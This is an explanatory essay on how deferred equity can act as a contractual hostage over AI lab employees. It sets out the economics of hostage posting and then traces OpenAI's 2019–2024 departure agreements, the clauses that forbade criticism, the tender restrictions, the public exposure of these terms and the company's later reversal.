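# Deferred equity and contractual hostages as ways of binding AI lab employees

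## What a contractual hostage is and how company shares become one

Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay their researchers and engineers largely in company shares. An employee earns the shares over several years and has few chances to sell them while the company stays private. Much of the employee's wealth can therefore remain for years in shares whose terms the employer wrote. If those terms let the company cancel the shares when the employee breaks a promise, the shares become what economists call a hostage, or a bond, which is something of value that one party to a bargain stands to lose by breaking its promise. The party that puts up the hostage (here the employee) is the giver, the party that can seize it (here the company) is the holder, and the act or omission that permits the seizure is the trigger.

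A rogue insider, who uses access to steal, sabotage or seize control of the company's technology, could set off such a trigger. So could a whistleblower, who reports danger or wrongdoing to managers, the authorities or the public. Depending on how the company's lawyers draft the trigger, either could lose the same $5 million, and much of the argument about these contracts is over which of the two they mostly stop. That argument became public in 2024, when reporters revealed that OpenAI had put at risk shares that departing employees had already earned, but the reasoning behind hostages is decades older than the AI industry.

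### Promises that courts cannot secure

Suing someone for breaking a contract takes years and money, and a judge often cannot establish what both parties know. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that people who cannot rely on the courts build protection into the bargain itself, with one party handing over a hostage to give the other a reason to believe its promise.

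In Williamson's model, a producer can make a buyer's goods with general equipment, which would serve other customers just as well, or with a specialised machine, which makes them at lower cost but is worthless for anything else. Both would do better with the machine, since the savings leave room for a lower price. But once the producer has bought it, the buyer can cancel the order and leave the producer with the loss. A producer who foresees this uses the general equipment or charges for the risk. If the buyer puts up a hostage worth as much as the machine, a buyer who cancels bears the machine's cost, and so cancels only when the goods are worth less than it would take to finish them. The buyer posts the hostage willingly in return for the lower price. Williamson distinguished such commitments from credible threats. He defined a commitment as one of a pair of reciprocal acts that protect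 a relationship, and a threat as a one-sided attempt to get an advantage over a rival.

Employment poses much the same problem. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) describes an employer who must decide whether to invest in a new employee by providing training and assistants and reorganising around that person's expertise. If the employer invests and the employee stays, both do better than they would without the investment. But the training also makes the employee attractive to other firms. An employee who takes the training and leaves does better still, while the employer ends up worse off than if it had never invested. An employer who expects the employee to act out of self-interest therefore doesn't invest, and both miss out on the gains.

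Raub then adds a first move in which the employee may put up a hostage, which the employee loses only by abusing the employer's trust. If the hostage is worth more to the employee than the extra gain from leaving, the employee will stay, so the employer, who can foresee this, invests. The hostage might be a contract clause requiring the employee to repay some of the training costs after leaving early. It can also be something outside a contract, such as a house the employee buys near the workplace, since taking a job far away would then mean the expense and upheaval of moving again.

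Raub takes his opening illustration from Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) began much of this work. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can make a promise of silence credible by confessing to a crime, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper, who could then ruin him if he talked. This bargain suits both of them but is bad for the police and any later victims of the kidnapper. The example is one of the earliest hostages in this literature, and it shows the theory's main limitation, which is that a hostage can make a promise credible whether or not anyone outside the bargain would want the promise kept.

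### Binding, compensating, signalling

Raub (2004), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, distinguishes three ways a hostage can support trust. It can bind the giver, who would lose more than they gain by breaching. It can compensate the holder if the giver breaches anyway. It can also serve as a signal, because the giver's willingness to put up a hostage lets the holder infer something they cannot observe directly.

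The two hostages in the employment example differ on these points. Repayment of training costs both binds the employee and compensates the employer, who receives the money. Buying a house does not compensate the employer, but it signals that the employee expects to stay, since someone who expected an offer from another city soon would probably have rented.

For an AI company worried about theft, binding matters most. Compensation does little to make up for the theft of a leading model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained system), because a competitor could use the copy for years and no court can make anyone forget it. Signalling may help screen out thieves, since a recruit who accepts pay spread over four years reveals an expectation of staying that long, while someone who plans to copy files and leave would presumably prefer cash. But if the trigger covers criticism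 as well as theft, the people most likely to turn the offer down include those who can imagine having something to criticise. The offer may then also screen out some of the most scrupulous candidates. How often this happens is an empirical question that the model can't settle.

### When a hostage is large enough

Let G be what the giver would gain by breaking the promise, H what the hostage is worth to the giver, and p the chance that the holder detects the breach and actually takes the hostage. A giver who compares expected gains and losses keeps the promise when

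G < p × H

In Raub's basic game, the holder always notices a breach, so the probability of detection, p, is 1 and the hostage only has to be worth more than the gain from the breach. Outside the model, p is often well below 1, so the hostage has to be worth more to deter the same breach.

A roofer can save $3,000 by laying a cheap membrane under the tiles, where the homeowner will never see it. The homeowner holds back $10,000 of the price for a year as a hostage and hires a surveyor, who has a one-in-four chance of spotting the substitution. The roofer's expected loss from cheating is a quarter of $10,000, or $2,500. That is less than the $3,000 saving, so the roofer cheats, even though the hostage is more than three times the gain. The homeowner can fix this by holding back more than $12,000 or by finding a better surveyor. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss rises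 to $4,000, which is more than the roofer would save by cheating.

That calculation assumes that an honest roofer always gets the money back. Suppose instead that the homeowner sometimes keeps it from a roofer who did nothing wrong, by mistake or out of greed, and call the chance of this q. Honest work now carries an expected loss too, of q × H, and the condition becomes

G < (p − q) × H

With p at 40 per cent and q at 15 per cent, the right-hand side is $2,500 and the roofer goes back to cheating. If the holder were equally likely to seize the hostage from honest and dishonest givers, even a very large hostage would not deter cheating and would only make people reluctant to do business with that holder.

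This also removes a strange feature of the simple model, which Raub points out. In that model, the giver would post a hostage of any size, because someone who means to keep the promise never expects to lose the hostage. Real employees don't do this. Contracts for the repayment of training costs, for example, usually cover only part of those costs. Raub attributes the difference partly to accidents, such as an employee falling ill and the employer's investment going to waste with no one at fault, and partly to the expense of posting hostages. His fuller model allows for both.

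H is the hostage's value to the giver, which can be far from its market price. Losing $1 million in shares may be a catastrophe for someone with no other savings but an annoyance for someone who has already sold $20 million of them. The giver must also know that the trigger exists, because a clause that nobody has read has no effect on behavior until someone mentions it. G includes anything the giver cares about gaining from a breach, such as money from a competitor, revenge, fame or a clear conscience. The condition does not distinguish harmful breaches from useful ones. If anything, a hostage deters public critics more than thieves, because critics break the promise under their own names and thieves try not to be identified.

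### The holder's temptation

The holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it even if the other party hasn't breached the contract. The economist David Friedman illustrates this in *The Hostage Problem* with a sale of rice. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels in a month at ten dollars a bushel. The seller worries that the buyer will find cheaper rice in the meantime and refuse delivery, so the seller asks for a deposit. This protects the seller, but the seller can now keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays the deposit instead, the buyer is tempted to keep it and refuse the rice.

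Friedman's remedy is for the buyer to hand over something that is precious to him but useless to the seller, namely his eldest son. The buyer then has a strong reason to turn up and pay, and the seller has no new reason to cheat because he gains nothing by keeping the son.

Williamson preferred hostages of this type on the same grounds. In his model, the holder can realise anything from none to all of the hostage's value, and the more it can realise, the greater the danger that it will engineer or invent a breach to collect. He gave the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less inclined to keep her. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman made a similar distinction in *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (1985), which examines how people could trade where no state enforces their agreements.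 One of his answers is hostages, which he distinguished from collateral. The holder can use or sell collateral, so the giver depends on the holder's good faith as much as the holder depends on the giver's.

Shares that a company can cancel are closer to Kronman's collateral than to Friedman's son. Suppose a company is worth $1 million and has 1,000 shares, each worth $1,000. If it cancels 50 that belonged to a former employee, the company is still worth $1 million, and each of the remaining 950 shares is worth about $1,053. The remaining owners have gained $50,000 between them, which is exactly what the former employee lost. In Williamson's terms, the holder realises the whole value of the hostage, which is the worst case. The managers who decide whether a trigger has occurred usually own shares themselves.

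At a company worth a trillion dollars, cancelling one $10 million holding raises the value of every other share by about a thousandth of one per cent, and it is hard to believe that anyone would frame an employee for that. The gain becomes significant only if the company cancels the shares of leavers as a class, and recruits would then soon value its shares at a discount or ask for cash. The greater danger is probably that a hostage that began as a commitment in Williamson's sense turns into a threat, which the company can use without ever seizing the shares. Once an employee has millions of dollars at the company's discretion, the company can ask for promises that were not part of the original bargain, and the employee has little choice but to agree.

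A hostage that is worthless to the holder also has a weakness, because the holder gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Friedman illustrates this with a story from the English civil war of the twelfth century. John Marshall, who was defending Newbury Castle against King Stephen, promised to surrender if no relief came within three days and gave his son William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil with which to make more sons. Stephen had overestimated what William was worth to John, and once John had broken his word, Stephen had nothing to gain from killing the boy. In the end he spared him. A company, by contrast, gains from cancelling an employee's shares, or at least loses nothing. This makes shares a dangerous hostage for the employee to give, but it also gives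 the employee good reason to believe that the company will carry out its threat.

### Pay as a bond

Economists applied this reasoning to wages before Williamson generalized it. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that new police officers and inspectors pay an entrance fee equal to the temptation to take bribes. Each year they would receive roughly the interest on that fee on top of their salary, and after an honest career they would get the fee back as a pension. An officer caught taking a bribe would lose both the job and the pension. Because officers put up the money themselves, the scheme need not cost the public more in wages.

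The obvious trouble is that few recruits can afford the fee. Edward Lazear's *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) offers a way round it, in which the employer builds up the bond out of the worker's own wages. Imagine a worker who produces $100,000 a year for twenty years. The firm pays $80,000 a year for the first ten and $120,000 a year for the last ten. Leaving interest aside, the total is the same as under level pay, but after ten years the firm owes the worker $200,000. A worker whom the firm catches shirking at that point, and dismisses, forfeits all of it. (The scheme also needs a fixed end date, because otherwise the firm would go on paying $120,000 for $100,000 worth of work; hence the title.)

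In Lazear's arrangement, the hostage is small in the first year, largest in the middle and small again near the end, when the firm has paid out most of what it owed. The firm's temptation to seize it rises and falls with its size. In year ten the firm could dismiss a blameless worker and keep $200,000, and the main deterrent is the damage to its reputation among workers it hopes to hire.

Both schemes take the bond from workers for conduct that most outsiders would also want to discourage. The public gains when police officers refuse bribes, and nobody's safety depends on a worker's freedom to shirk. Neither Becker and Stigler nor Lazear had in mind a worker who loses the bond for telling outsiders that something is wrong.

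### From a grant to money in the bank

Share-based pay resembles Lazear's scheme, except that the deferred pay has a market price. The company first grants an employee either options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed exercise price, or restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once the employee has met certain conditions. The main condition is continued service, and meeting it is called vesting. American technology companies commonly use a four-year vesting schedule, under which employees who leave in the first year receive none of the grant.

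An employee might receive a grant of 4,800 units at a company whose shares are worth $80, with 1,200 units vesting after the first year and 100 a month after that. If the employee leaves after thirty months, they keep 3,000 units, worth $240,000, and the other 1,800, worth $144,000, go back to the company. This is the usual form of forfeiture, which is the loss of pay or shares that the company had promised or credited but not yet delivered. Leaving triggers the loss, whatever the reason. Unvested units therefore serve mainly to keep people, but they also discipline those who stay, because the company can trigger the loss by firing them.

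An employee who leaves would normally keep the 3,000 vested units, having already done the work for them. These units are a hostage only if a document, often a plan or partnership agreement that the employee accepted years earlier, lets the company cancel them or buy them back cheaply. Once the employee has received shares outright or sold them for cash, the company needs a clawback, which takes back what the employee already has. The difference matters a lot in practice, because the company can cancel vested units by changing its own records, which the employee has to go to court to reverse, but it usually has to sue to recover money already in the employee's account.

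Employees may be unable to turn their shares into cash even after they vest. A private company's shares have no public market, and the company's rules generally forbid holders to sell without its consent. Employees wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for holders to sell some of their shares at a set price, to outside investors or to the company itself. The company decides when to hold one, how much each person may sell and whether former employees may take part. Someone excluded from a tender keeps the shares but can't sell them to pay a mortgage, so a company with no power to cancel anyone's shares may still be able to use them as a hostage. Options add further pressure, because many American companies give leavers only about ninety days to exercise them. A leaver may have to find the exercise price, and sometimes a tax payment, for shares they can't yet sell.

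At the leading AI companies these sales have become very large. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June 2026 at US$14 billion, and quotes a description of tenders as "just a release valve for liquidity". In August OpenAI completed another tender, of about $7 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. Both current and former employees could sell, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO"), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article counts three such sales at OpenAI, totaling more than $15 billion. The company can no longer cancel shares that employees have sold in this way.

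### How much employees have at stake

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, because it had to publish them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before listing on a stock market, confirmed in October that the company's ordinary shares had no public market. On 19 November the shares began trading on Nasdaq, at an offer price of $83.

Anthropic's final prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At $83 a share, these were worth $232.5 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the average was $43.9 million per employee. The options' average exercise price was only $2.91, so exercising them all would reduce the total by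 only $5.2 billion, before tax.

An average of this sort is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, since early employees hold far more than recent ones and some of the awards may belong to people who have left. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports model-based estimates from Hill.com that nearly every employee holds more than $1 million, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If the 2,800 all still work there, they are slightly more than half the staff, which would put the median holding somewhere near $10 million. These are outsiders' estimates, and the true median could be a good deal lower.

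If a company could seize all of an employee's $10 million in shares, and had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting a breach, the expected loss would be $1 million, which would outweigh any smaller gain from the breach. The threat depends on whether the company's contracts allow such a seizure, but few employers have ever had so much of their employees' money within reach.

A stock market listing gradually weakens a company's hold on its staff. They can sell their shares on the exchange without waiting for the company to arrange a tender, but for the first few months they are usually bound by a lock-up, an agreement by insiders not to sell until a set date. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the terms Anthropic filed on 10 November let current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders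 sell up to a tenth of their locked-up holdings from the first day of trading. Further releases could follow 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, the last in early February 2027.

After that, an Anthropic employee can sell vested shares for cash on most trading days, and the company could recover the money only through a clawback. The listing doesn't let employees sell shares they have yet to earn. EconoTimes notes that none of the restricted stock units counted in the prospectus had met their service condition by 19 November. At the offer price, those units alone were worth about $85 billion.

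## OpenAI's departure agreements, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI had documents that let it cancel employees' vested equity and others that let it stop them from selling it. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit and later added a for-profit arm, which the non-profit controlled and which capped investors' returns. Instead of ordinary shares, employees received units in a holding company, Aestas, that vested over time. By early 2024, when investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, many early employees held units worth millions of dollars. From 2019 onwards, departing employees could lose all their units, including vested ones, if they declined to sign an agreement that the company presented only when they left.

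The journalist Kelsey Piper made the arrangement public in May 2024 in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She also obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and published the most important ones, so readers can follow the arrangement step by step.

### The sixty-day line

A recruit accepted units by signing a grant agreement. Section 4 required anyone who left with vested units to sign a release of claims within sixty days or lose the units. In such a release, a departing employee normally gives up legal claims against the company, such as a claim for an unpaid bonus or for unfair dismissal, and employers often ask for one in return for severance pay. A recruit who read the section closely would have expected to sign a waiver of that sort on leaving, but few people seem to have given it much thought.

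In the 2024 version of its separation letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees that they had to sign a release within sixty days "in order to retain such Units". The release ran to twenty numbered paragraphs and required the employee to give up legal claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. The employee also promised, with no end date, not to make disparaging or derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise covered statements about the company's officers, directors, employees, investors and lawyers as well. American law already lets a company sue over damaging falsehoods, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds a ban on damaging opinions and truths, including truths that are already public.

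The employee also promised to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If a family member told anyone else, the employee was in breach. A former employee therefore couldn't explain to a reporter, or to a colleague who was thinking of resigning, why they were staying silent.

Signatories could still give information to federal and state agencies, obey court orders and take part in collective action that labour law protects. But they gave up any money that an agency might recover on their behalf, a term that whistleblowers later raised in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They also had to notify OpenAI's personnel department promptly of any court order they obeyed.

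If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover the units along with damages and its legal costs. Employees who signed to avoid losing their units could therefore still lose them later for speaking. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's lawyers.

A contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something. In the first paragraph of the release, OpenAI's consideration was letting the employee keep units that had already vested. It offered no severance pay and did not promise to refrain from criticising the employee. The employee was in effect promising lifelong silence in exchange for something they had already earned by working. A court might well have refused to enforce this, but an employee would have had to risk the units to find out.

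### Seven days, and a second threat

Although the grant agreement allowed sixty days to sign, OpenAI's representatives pressed people to sign much sooner. In her second report for Vox, Piper described two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. One departing employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and the company answered that failing to sign "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book".

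A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer, especially one who understands units in a capped-profit company's holding company. Most departing employees gave in. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

One former employee refused to sign the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI sent him new papers instead of arguing that it had the right to cancel his units. The new threat was that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but would have no practical way to sell them while OpenAI remained private. Piper pointed out that OpenAI could carry out this threat and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

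Both threats were based on the holding company's documents. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April, opens with a notice that the company exists to advance OpenAI's mission of developing safe artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people) for the benefit of humanity, and that this duty comes before profit. According to Vox, the incorporation documents gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce any dismissed employee's vested holding to zero. It had the same discretion over who could sell in a tender.

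CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that these documents also let OpenAI buy out anyone who had left, at any time, for the "fair market value" of their units. With each grant, employees had sent the US tax authorities a form that listed the units' fair market value as $0. That was the value on the day of the grant, and a later buyout would presumably have used a later value, but former employees still asked the company whether it could take their units for nothing.

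Former employees were already at a disadvantage in the tender offers, whether or not they had signed a departure agreement. OpenAI had held three rounds by June 2024, the first in mid-2021 and the third ending in March 2024. Current employees sold first, and former employees typically sold months later. In at least two rounds, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees up to $2 million. Under those limits, someone with $10 million in units could sell everything in one round before resigning but would need five rounds afterwards, and OpenAI hoped to hold about one a year.

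Former employees who had gone to a competitor could not join the tender and sold through separate deals. OpenAI told staff that the law required it to give all sellers in a tender the same information, which had included unpublished financial data and details of negotiations with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to exclude a rival's employees, but it doesn't explain why someone who left for a university should sell only a fifth as much as a current employee. OpenAI's reason for separating current from former staff was that it wanted to avoid delaying its own employees' sales and to learn how much they meant to sell before it committed to terms for leavers.

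Lawyers were less shocked by OpenAI's control over share resales. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but was far from alone, since private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their shares. OpenAI was unusual in using that discretion to obtain a promise of silence.

### How the agreements became public

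Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the spring of 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the release and expected to lose units worth nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The promise to keep the release secret was part of the release itself, so Kokotajlo had never made it and could say publicly what he expected to lose by refusing.

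In mid-May Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike's first public statement was "I resigned", and for several days outsiders speculated about what had happened. Leike then said he thought the company had put products ahead of safety, but most former employees said nothing. On 17 May Piper reported that the exit papers forbade them to criticise the company for life.

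After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the provision about cancelling it should never have been in any company document. He took responsibility and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In an internal message leaked to Piper, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

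Piper's second report, on 22 May, focused on who had signed the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president for people, had signed the separation letter that contained the sixty-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. All three signatures on the signature page of the April 2023 incorporation document were Altman's. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon did not answer the question, but replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

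Altman's signatures prove little more than that he had the chance to read the document. Chief executives sign long corporate agreements on their lawyers' advice, and one could miss a few clauses in a holding company's terms. The separation letter is harder to explain, because it was short, it stated the condition in plain English, and Kwon had signed it as general counsel, the company's senior lawyer. OpenAI may have added his signature without showing him each letter, as companies often do with routine letters. But someone at OpenAI understood the condition well enough to remind reluctant departing employees of it by email.

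Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, said in an April 2025 declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the departure agreements and how involved he was in them, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration supported a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge declined to accept the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

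### The company's defence

In its defence, OpenAI said that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign, and had never made anyone sell their units back for $0. It told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". It called the wording a mistake that did not reflect its values. Kwon's message implies that the company had noticed the problem before journalists reported it.

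The central claim is probably true. Piper and CNBC both spoke to several former employees, some of them angry, and neither reported a cancellation. The statement about tenders covers less than it seems to, because two people can sell at the same price while one of them sells five times as much and several months sooner.

The absence of cancellations is also what one would expect if the threat worked. OpenAI had threatened to cancel the units of people who refused to sign, and hardly anyone refused. The record would show restraint only if many people had refused and kept their units. It also could not reassure departing employees who did not know about it, had seven days to decide, and had received an email from the company warning that their equity might suffer.

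### The reversal

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses in other documents, CNBC (2024) reported. The standard papers for new leavers would no longer include a ban on criticism. The company confirmed to Bloomberg that it was releasing a majority of past employees, except where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (*OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). In a mutual clause the company also promises not to criticise the employee, so a release would have freed both sides. Such clauses were mostly for senior people. Piper named Sutskever as one person with such a clause and thought the OpenAI executives who had left to found Anthropic likely had them too.

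OpenAI sent former employees different letters. It told some that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" and released others from particular clauses. One person, who had worked there in 2017 and had never held units, wanted to announce the release but noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret was still in force. This person asked the personnel department for permission to mention that the agreement had existed, and received it. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who by then led research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that the parties could change the release's terms only in a document both had signed, so the legal force of an email from one of them was unclear.

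The May promises left open who could sell their equity. One former employee wrote to the company that he and others still could not "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity", and asked under what circumstances it would exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He had received no answer by 11 June.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter proposing four principles for the companies. The first was that a company should neither forbid criticism about risks nor retaliate for it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording covers excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their equity. The second was that companies should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.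 The third was that they should let employees raise risks openly, provided the employees protected trade secrets.

The fourth principle, which went furthest, was that employees who had tried other channels without success should be free to publicly disclose confidential information about risks. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes a remark that Kokotajlo, a signatory, made to the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first.

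Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two of the seven who had left. OpenAI had promised twelve days earlier not to take away vested units, so these six either doubted the promise or feared some other loss. The current employees, for instance, could still lose their jobs and with them all their unvested units.

Later in June OpenAI changed the tender rules. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people who had gone to competitors would sell alongside other former employees, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. The company also promised not to enforce the forced-buyout clause and to revise its documents. Current employees would still get priority if sellers offered more units than investors wanted. OpenAI did not mention the times it had let current staff,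 and usually only them, donate units to charity and take the tax benefit.

A tender offer that December was the first large test of the new rules, which allowed even former employees at rival companies to sell. Fortune (2024) noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, by then leaders of Anthropic, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still held.

### Why an unused threat was enough

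The giver of the hostage was the departing employee, and OpenAI held it through Aestas. Several different events could trigger a loss.

| Trigger | What OpenAI could do | What it changed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The leaver did not sign the release within sixty days | Cancel the vested units | Promised in May never to do so |
| A signatory criticised OpenAI, revealed the release or leaked secrets | Recover the units, with damages and legal costs | Lifted the ban on criticism for most signatories; duties of confidentiality from the time of hiring remained |
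| The leaver refused to sign, or broke company policy as OpenAI judged it | Exclude the leaver from tender offers | Promised in June to admit current and former staff with equal limits |
| OpenAI dismissed the employee | Reduce the vested holding to zero | Promised in May never to take away vested equity |
| The employee left for any reason | Buy the units at "fair market value" | Promised in June not to enforce the clause |

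The release covered confidential information as well as criticism, so an insider who stole model weights would have breached it, but theft is harder to detect than criticism. The sixty-day condition did even less to prevent theft, because a thief who wanted to avoid attention would simply sign the release. The people most likely to hesitate were those who expected to criticize OpenAI and took their own promises seriously.

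OpenAI's power to take units from employees it dismissed comes closest to a deterrent against a rogue insider, because the company could have used it against anyone it caught. Unlike the departure papers, it also applied to people who still had access to OpenAI's systems. But the company didn't have to give a reason for using it, and could have used it just as easily against an employee it had fired for alerting a regulator.

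In Williamson's terms, the demand for silence was a threat rather than a commitment, because OpenAI made it after the work was done, when the employee had nothing left to bargain with. The employee had agreed when recruited to sign a release, but had not seen its terms.

The threat could also work on employees who doubted that OpenAI would carry it out. Suppose a leaver holds $2 million in vested units and values the freedom to criticise OpenAI at $50,000. Signing makes sense if the leaver thinks the chance of losing the units is greater than one in forty, even if they are almost sure that the company is bluffing. A sincere critic may still not place a high personal value on the freedom to warn about safety, because most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people.

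Departing employees would have seen less risk of losing their equity if they had known that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's, but the secrecy clause stopped those who signed from comparing notes. OpenAI had good reason never to carry out the threat, because a cancellation would probably have led to a lawsuit and exposed the arrangement, but employees had no safe way to discover this.

### How many people it silenced

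Shortly after Piper's reports, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, listed former employees and estimated that over 500 of them might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. The list included people who had gone on to work on AI policy or safety testing, some at government institutes in the United States and Britain. The post argued that it was hard to trust someone to judge OpenAI fairly while they were under a secret duty not to criticise it.

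The title refers to a way for internet companies to reveal that the government has ordered them to hand over customers' data, even if they are forbidden to mention the order. A company publishes a statement that it has never received such an order, and removes the statement if one arrives. The post invited former employees who were free of the agreement to announce it, so that readers could infer more from the others' silence.

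The figure of 500 is an upper estimate of signatories because it includes people who had signed nothing. Three people on the original list soon reported that they had never signed, and others had left before any units vested. The small number of public releases is also a poor measure of how many people were still under the ban. Piper wrote in the comments on the post that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier had all received releases, and that many others had since confirmed theirs. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she had not heard from anyone who signed after 2019 and did not receive the email. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive it, but could get a release if they asked.

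None of this shows how many people would otherwise have spoken. Estimating that would require knowing what signatories wanted to say and what else held them back, and the few who have described their reasons give different ones. Barnes, who had signed, sold all her units in 2023. She wrote that she was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that the company could take them back or prevent a sale, and that fear of a financial penalty had not affected her decisions. Having signed may still have influenced her, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept agreements and could be trusted with secrets.

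Barnes thought that she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies openly, but she attributed most of this to causes other than the non-disparagement clause. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered what people had seen at work. Companies could also retaliate informally against critics, for example by cooperating less on research or treating their friends inside the company badly. And many researchers preferred to be neutral experts. If she is right, the clause mattered mainly for criticism based on public information, and removing it left the largest obstacle in place.

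Jacob Hilton, another signatory who later helped write the open letter, thought that some people had felt quite constrained while others might never have noticed the clause. He also disagreed with the *Canaries* post about what the release covered. The post's compilers had read a ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on almost anything that might reduce the company's value, which could include helping to write a regulation. Hilton thought it meant only that former employees should not steal those relationships. The compilers replied that they were not lawyers and might be wrong. A signatory who was just as unsure, and had units at stake, would have had good reason to assume the broader meaning and avoid anything that might breach it.

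OpenAI's emails to departing employees who were reluctant to sign prove that it used the threat, but it did not stop Kokotajlo from refusing. The others may have kept quiet out of fear, loyalty, contentment or a dislike of publicity. The secrecy clause was harmful partly because it made these motives impossible to tell apart.

### OpenAI's terms since its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a company that has ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. Its current share agreements and exit papers do not appear to be public. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock market listing, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). American companies usually have to attach their main share plans to the public version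 of such a filing. Until that version appears, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept its promise to rewrite the clauses or has merely stopped using them.

About 600 OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025, and roughly 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Those 75 sold about $2.25 billion of shares in total. The August 2026 tender was open to former staff, as the 2024 promise required. In December 2025 OpenAI ended a restriction on vesting for new hires, Fortune (2025) reported. With earlier vesting, new employees forfeit less if they leave after a few months, but they also have earned shares at stake sooner if the contract still lets the company take them.

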